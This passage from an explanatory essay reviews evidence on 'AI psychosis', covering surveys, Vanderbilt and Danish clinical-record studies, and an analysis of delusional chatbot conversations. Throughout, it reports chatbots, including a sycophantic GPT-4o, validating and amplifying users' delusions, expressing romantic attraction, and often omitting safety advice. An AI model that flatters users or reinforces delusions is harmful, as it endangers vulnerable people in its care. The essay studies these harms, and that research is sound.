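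The people affected may be different this time, too. Mason and colleagues (2014), in *Ever-present threats from information technology*, observed that almost everyone in the published cases of internet delusions was relatively unfamiliar with the technology. Sakata's patients often worked in fields like engineering, and Ms. A understood how language models work. This difference may come partly from how doctors find the cases. Sakata works in San Francisco, and someone who has exchanged hundreds of messages with a chatbot is unlikely to be a novice.

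### Moral panic, and a machine that answers

Michael Halassa, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, suspects that media coverage is part of the problem. He wrote *AI Psychosis? Not So Fast* in response to reporting by The New York Times and Futurism, not to Sakata. He objects to headlines that cast chatbots as predators, and argues that such stories influence how people experience chatbots and later explain their distress. Some people, he suggests, may unconsciously take on the role of "AI victim" because it is easier to accept than a vulnerability of their own. He wants clinical experience and research to guide the response, "not moral panic".

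Au Yeung and colleagues describe a similar process, which philosophers call a looping effect: a label changes how people understand themselves, and their behaviour then changes what the label covers. The researchers add that someone might first come across the label "AI psychosis" online, or even in conversation with a chatbot.

Halassa offers no case in which this happened, but it is plausible. By the summer of 2025, worried relatives could have read several prominent articles about chatbots and delusions. Those articles may have shaped what they told Sakata but could not have altered the transcripts, so this possibility weakens the relatives' accounts more. Someone in the middle of a grandiose delusion also seems unlikely to claim to be a victim, because they are more likely to feel chosen than harmed. The claim would be more appealing after recovery, when the person is looking for an explanation.

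The main reply to both the historical argument and the moral-panic argument is that chatbots, unlike television, answer their users. Torous, who is otherwise sceptical about AI psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette that nobody would reasonably say radio or television makes people psychotic. He can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, because it is a one-way medium. But AI "really does talk to you", he said, and it can validate unreasonable thoughts or express romantic attraction in conversations that last for days or months. Since the patient is right that the chatbot is replying, the doctor has to argue about what the replies mean.

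Halassa concedes much of this. He compares chatbots to private journals and online forums, which can also feed a strange idea, but he thinks a chatbot is a far stronger amplifier because it responds and builds on what the user has written. He also accepts that some reported cases involved people with no apparent history of mental illness, and says this might be unprecedented if it holds up. He sees the mechanism much as Sakata does and objects mostly to the headlines.

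However, some earlier cases also involved a medium that could reply. In 2011 Israeli psychiatrists described three people with no previous psychiatric history who became psychotic during intense online relationships with strangers. Unlike those strangers, chatbots are available at any hour and tend to agree with the user. Au Yeung and colleagues report that in simulated conversations based on press accounts, every model tested reinforced delusions to some degree, and the models offered safety advice in only about 40% of the turns that called for it.

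A chatbot can also contradict a user's delusion, which a television can't do either. OpenAI's 2025 report includes a sample reply telling a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts that this is impossible. In more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated grading found that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose and graded those tests itself, but a gap that wide suggests the risk depends heavily on which model a person uses. Sakata's patients fell ill before that update, so even if chatbots worsened their psychosis, the same conversations might go differently with a newer model.

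## What have larger studies found since?

Later in August 2025, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is by surveying his readers, and described the results in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He didn't tell readers the subject in advance, so that people who knew of a case would be no more likely to take part. The survey asked whether anyone "close to you" had shown signs of it, meaning the reader, family, co-workers or the reader's 100 closest friends. Of the 4,156 people who responded, about 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases in total.

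Alexander assumed that each reader had 50 relatives and co-workers on top of the 100 friends. That made 623,400 close contacts and a rate of about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

He checked the method by asking how many of the same contacts had an identical twin or were called Michael. The survey gave 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the known figures of 0.4% and 1.3%. This is good support for the assumption of 150 contacts, which looks like the shakiest step. It is weaker support for the 77 cases, because people may not know about their friends' delusions as they know their names. Readers could also have counted contacts who were annoyingly enthusiastic but not psychotic.

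Readers' descriptions suggest that this happened fairly often. Alexander could classify 66 cases, and he set aside 6 that didn't seem psychotic, such as people who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. Of the other 60, 19 already had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder, and 19 had a major risk factor such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Another 16 had no known risk factor but had only become what he called "crackpottish". The remaining 6 had no known risk factor and seemed fully psychotic, so he put the strict rate at a tenth of the loose one, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

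The strict rate therefore depends on six people whom Alexander never met. With so few cases, chance could easily have made the number three or ten. Cases counted as having "no known risk factor" if the reader didn't mention one, and people often don't know about a friend's drug use or family history. Alexander acknowledged that his readers are richer and keener on AI than most people, and he offered the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, such cases would add less than 4% to the usual number of new psychosis cases, an increase too small for any one clinic to notice.

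### The Vanderbilt records

Doctors' notes are a better source than friends' impressions, though they also have gaps. On 7 October 2026, *JAMA Psychiatry* published the largest study of such notes, by Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Psychiatric News reports that they began the study after clinicians there noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI.

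*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* is a preprint based on the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded those that had nothing to do with AI or in which the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters then read the notes of the 73 patients who remained.

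The raters classed 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total (about 1 in 7,700), as having AI psychosis, meaning that the notes linked their psychosis to chatbot use. Another 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no evidence of chatbot use in their notes. This group was as large as the AI psychosis group, which fits the older pattern of patients taking themes from the culture around them. Some of these patients may, however, have used chatbots without telling anyone.

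In the AI psychosis group, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of the neutral users, according to Лищук (2026) in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, a report for the Russian science site N+1. The groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts.

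Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable because "they are hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. On her account, the illness leads the person to the chatbot, which then makes it worse. That is plausible, but the 61% could have other explanations. The AI psychosis patients were significantly younger than the others, and young people are more likely both to be having a first episode and to use chatbots heavily. Doctors also tend to take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have treated for years, so they may record chatbot use more often in a first episode.

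The raters also sorted the 28 cases by Flathers, Roux and Torous's four roles. They judged the chatbot an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in 6, a catalyst in 3 and a co-author in 1. Since 17 of the patients were in a first episode, the raters must have decided in at least 14 of those cases that the chatbot had not set off the illness. This supports what Sakata usually says in interviews much more than it supports "because of AI". But the raters relied on notes that other clinicians had written for other purposes. To tell a catalyst from an amplifier, they needed to know whether symptoms began before the heavy chatbot use, which hospital notes often don't record.

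Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The study covered about 40 months, 23 of them after the release, so only about 16 cases would have come after it if they had been spread evenly. This excess is poor evidence against GPT-4o in particular, because far more people were using chatbots by 2025, and doctors had begun to read about AI psychosis and ask about it. Only 54% of the AI psychosis patients had notes that matched the search for "ChatGPT", so some of the others may have used different products.

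The researchers acknowledge that they studied a single medical centre and used a rating system that has not been clinically validated. A keyword search also can't find chatbot use that nobody asked about or wrote down. The researchers conclude that AI psychosis is "an infrequent but real phenomenon". Their evidence supports "infrequent" only for documented cases. "Real" is fair if it means that doctors at Vanderbilt were describing such patients, but the raters were looking for records that fitted a predefined category, so they could not test whether it is a distinct condition.

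### The Danish records

Østergaard, who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions, ran a similar search in Denmark with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the team searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings generated with ChatGPT. The notes covered nearly 54,000 patients and were written between September 2022 and June 2025 in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region.

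The search produced 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Delusions had worsened in 11 of these patients. In 6, the concern was suicidal thoughts or questions about self-injury, and in 5 it was an eating disorder, with patients using the chatbot to fixate on calories. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in possibly helpful ways, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

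The number of notes describing possible harm rose over time. Østergaard said in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the rise was probably due to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He also called the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg", because staff don't routinely ask about chatbots. The notes very likely do miss cases of harm, but they very likely miss harmless use too, since a doctor has even less reason to write it down. Nobody can say what share of users came to harm without knowing how many of the 54,000 patients used chatbots.

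Østergaard and his colleagues say they have not shown causation. In their preprint, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, they conclude that some patients would probably benefit from using chatbots less or not at all. Østergaard went further in the university's announcement, saying that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. This is sensible medical advice, because a patient with schizophrenia loses little by being cautious, but it overstates what the notes can establish.

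### Why the counts don't match

Sakata reported 12 cases in under eight months, or more than 1.5 a month. After GPT-4o's release, all of Vanderbilt's mental health services recorded about one a month. It seems odd that a single trainee would see cases more often than a whole medical centre.

| | Cases | Out of | Period | How the cases came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakata | 12 | His own patients, total unpublished | Under 8 months | Patients, relatives and transcripts |
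| Alexander | 77 | An assumed 623,400 contacts of readers | About a year | Readers' recollections |
| Denmark | 11 with worse delusions | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 34 months | Keyword search of notes |
| Vanderbilt | 28 | 215,712 mental health patients | About 40 months | Keyword search of notes |

The results differ mainly because the patient groups differ. Sakata's cases came from his hospital patients, among whom psychosis is common. The Vanderbilt study covered everyone who received mental health care, many of whom would have come for depression or anxiety. If Sakata treated a hypothetical 200 inpatients in those months, his 12 cases would be 6% of them, several hundred times the Vanderbilt share. Sakata was also more likely to ask about chatbots than the many clinicians whose notes the Vanderbilt study relied on.

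Local differences and chance may matter too. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatry professor at Sakata's university and lead author of the report on Ms. A, had seen "a handful" of cases by early 2026, according to UCSF.

Vanderbilt's 1 in 7,700 and Alexander's 1 in 8,000 are similar by coincidence and don't confirm each other. The Vanderbilt figure covers psychiatric patients over more than three years and counts only people with a psychotic diagnosis, while Alexander's covers ordinary acquaintances over about one year and includes people who had merely become eccentric. Psychiatric patients should have a much higher rate than people's friends and co-workers, so accurate measurements of the same thing would have given very different results. The Danish hospital records are more comparable to Vanderbilt's. They include 11 patients with worsened delusions, or about 1 in 4,900, which is close to the Vanderbilt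 rate given how few cases there are, but both studies probably undercount cases in the same way.

### Which way the influence runs

None of these counts shows whether heavy chatbot use leads to psychosis or the other way round. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, the Buck and Maheux survey that Bokhari and colleagues cited, examined the question among generative AI users. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux gave Americans aged 18 to 25 a standard screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis, then compared high and low scorers among the 846 who had used generative AI.

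| | High scorers (241) | Low scorers (605) |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots several times a day | 22% | 10% |
| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 18% | 10% |
| Usually spend more than 30 minutes per session | 13% | 10% |
| Regard AI as a therapist | 46% | 22% |
| Say AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17% | 3% |

The difference in session length was small enough to be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists long use among the significant findings. This slightly weakens the idea that long, absorbing conversations are the danger, since high scorers differed more in how often they used a chatbot than in how long each session lasted.

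People who had used generative AI scored almost the same on the screening questionnaire as people who never had (13.9 against 13.1). Users should have scored clearly higher if any use at all were enough to produce symptoms. But only 106 people had never used it, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. It also doesn't test whether heavy use is harmful.

Buck and Maheux say that their data could be explained by psychosis risk leading to chatbot use, chatbot use leading to symptoms, a third factor causing both, or a mixture of these. They questioned everyone only once, so the data can't show which explanation is correct. Their questions about delusions also overlap with the screening questionnaire. Someone who suspects that others control their thoughts will score highly on both, whether or not a chatbot contributed to the suspicion. The survey is most useful as a reminder that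 psychosis could be more common among frequent users even if chatbots were harmless.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots. Most of these people came to the study through a support group for people who believed AI had harmed them. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning an apparent belief in something impossible or wildly implausible. It flagged 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots'.

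Mehta and colleagues then built a statistical model with four kinds of influence: user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and each on its own later messages. In the model, every delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and the effect fades with each turn. If new delusional messages arrive before the effect of the old ones has faded, the influence builds up. They fitted the model with and without the chatbot's influence on the user, and the full version matched the conversations far better.

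A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. The largest influence overall was the chatbot's on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, and raised the odds of delusional messages from the user by nearly 50%. Sakata's "hallucinatory mirror" therefore captures only part of the pattern, because a mirror only reflects the user, while the chatbot was also influenced by its own earlier messages.

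The finding that chatbots influence users depends on timing. Statisticians say that a chatbot's messages "Granger-cause" a user's messages if they help predict what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Mehta and colleagues stress that this does not prove the chatbot influences the user, because something outside the conversation, such as a worsening manic episode, could drive both sets of messages.

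Errors in the labels are another problem. Compared with human raters, the language model missed about a fifth of the users' delusional messages, and about a third of those it flagged were false alarms. If it misses a user's delusional message and the chatbot replies with a delusional message of its own, the reply carries information about the user's state of mind that the label left out. The reply will then help predict the user's next message even if it had no effect on the user. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats the labels as free of error. Some of the chatbots' apparent influence on users could come from these labeling errors, but it is hard to say how much.

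The 19 donors also already believed that a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers had no conversations from similar users who stayed well, and no medical records to show who was sleepless, manic or taking drugs. The study is the best evidence so far that a feedback loop can occur within a conversation, but it doesn't show how often one occurs or whether these people would have become ill anyway.

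### Studies that could separate cause from symptom

Sarma and his UCSF colleagues are working with Stanford researchers on a study of chat logs and treatment records that could supply the missing medical information. UCSF Magazine reported in its Fall 2026 issue that the team was inviting patients at the university's psychiatry and behavioural health clinics to send in their logs. The patients include people with depression and other conditions, so the researchers can check whether psychotic patients' conversations are unusual. The article gives no results.

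The project's main aim is to find markers of illness in the logs. Sarma told UCSF that companies might use such markers to restrict someone's access during a crisis or to alert a child's parents. A marker can be useful for these purposes whether it is a cause of the illness or a symptom. To learn about cause, the team will need logs that begin before the patient fell ill and reliable dates for the first symptoms. Patients who share their logs may also differ from those who don't, especially if paranoia makes some unwilling.

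Sakata doesn't appear to have commented publicly on any of these studies or published his own research on the question. In August 2025, he proposed something close to Sarma's idea. TBPN Digest reports that he wanted AI companies to run a second AI system that would watch conversations for unusual patterns and step in with a reality check.

A study that followed people at high risk of psychosis over time would probably be the most informative next step. Researchers would record participants' chatbot use, sleep, drug use and symptoms every few weeks, before anyone knew who would fall ill, and could then see which changed first. Roughly a fifth of people whom specialist clinics class as high-risk develop psychosis within about two years, so the study could be fairly small. By a standard calculation, about 300 heavy chatbot users and 300 light users would usually be enough to detect a rise in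 that rate from 20% to 30%. In the general population, where new cases are much rarer, detecting even a doubling would require following nearly 90,000 people in each group for a year.

The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* also calls for long-term studies, but of whole populations, to establish how common these harms are. Both kinds of study would be useful, but neither would remove every confounder, because people who choose to use chatbots heavily will still differ from those who don't.

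Only an experiment could deal with that, and Mehta and colleagues rightly say that it would be unethical to try to provoke delusions. But a trial could test protection instead, by randomly assigning half of a group of high-risk chatbot users to a version that agrees less readily, or to advice on cutting down. If fewer people in that half became psychotic than in the other half, that would be strong evidence that ordinary chatbot use had been contributing. According to Petrova, Østergaard has suggested controlled experiments on how a chatbot's behaviour affects symptoms.

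Changes to the chatbots offer an easier test. When a company replaces a sycophantic model with a less agreeable one, millions of people get the new version on the same day for reasons unrelated to their health. If chatbots make psychosis worse, hospital admissions among heavy users should then fall compared with admissions among everyone else. Researchers would need to link companies' usage data to hospital records, with patients' consent. The UCSF and Stanford team is collecting such data on a small scale.
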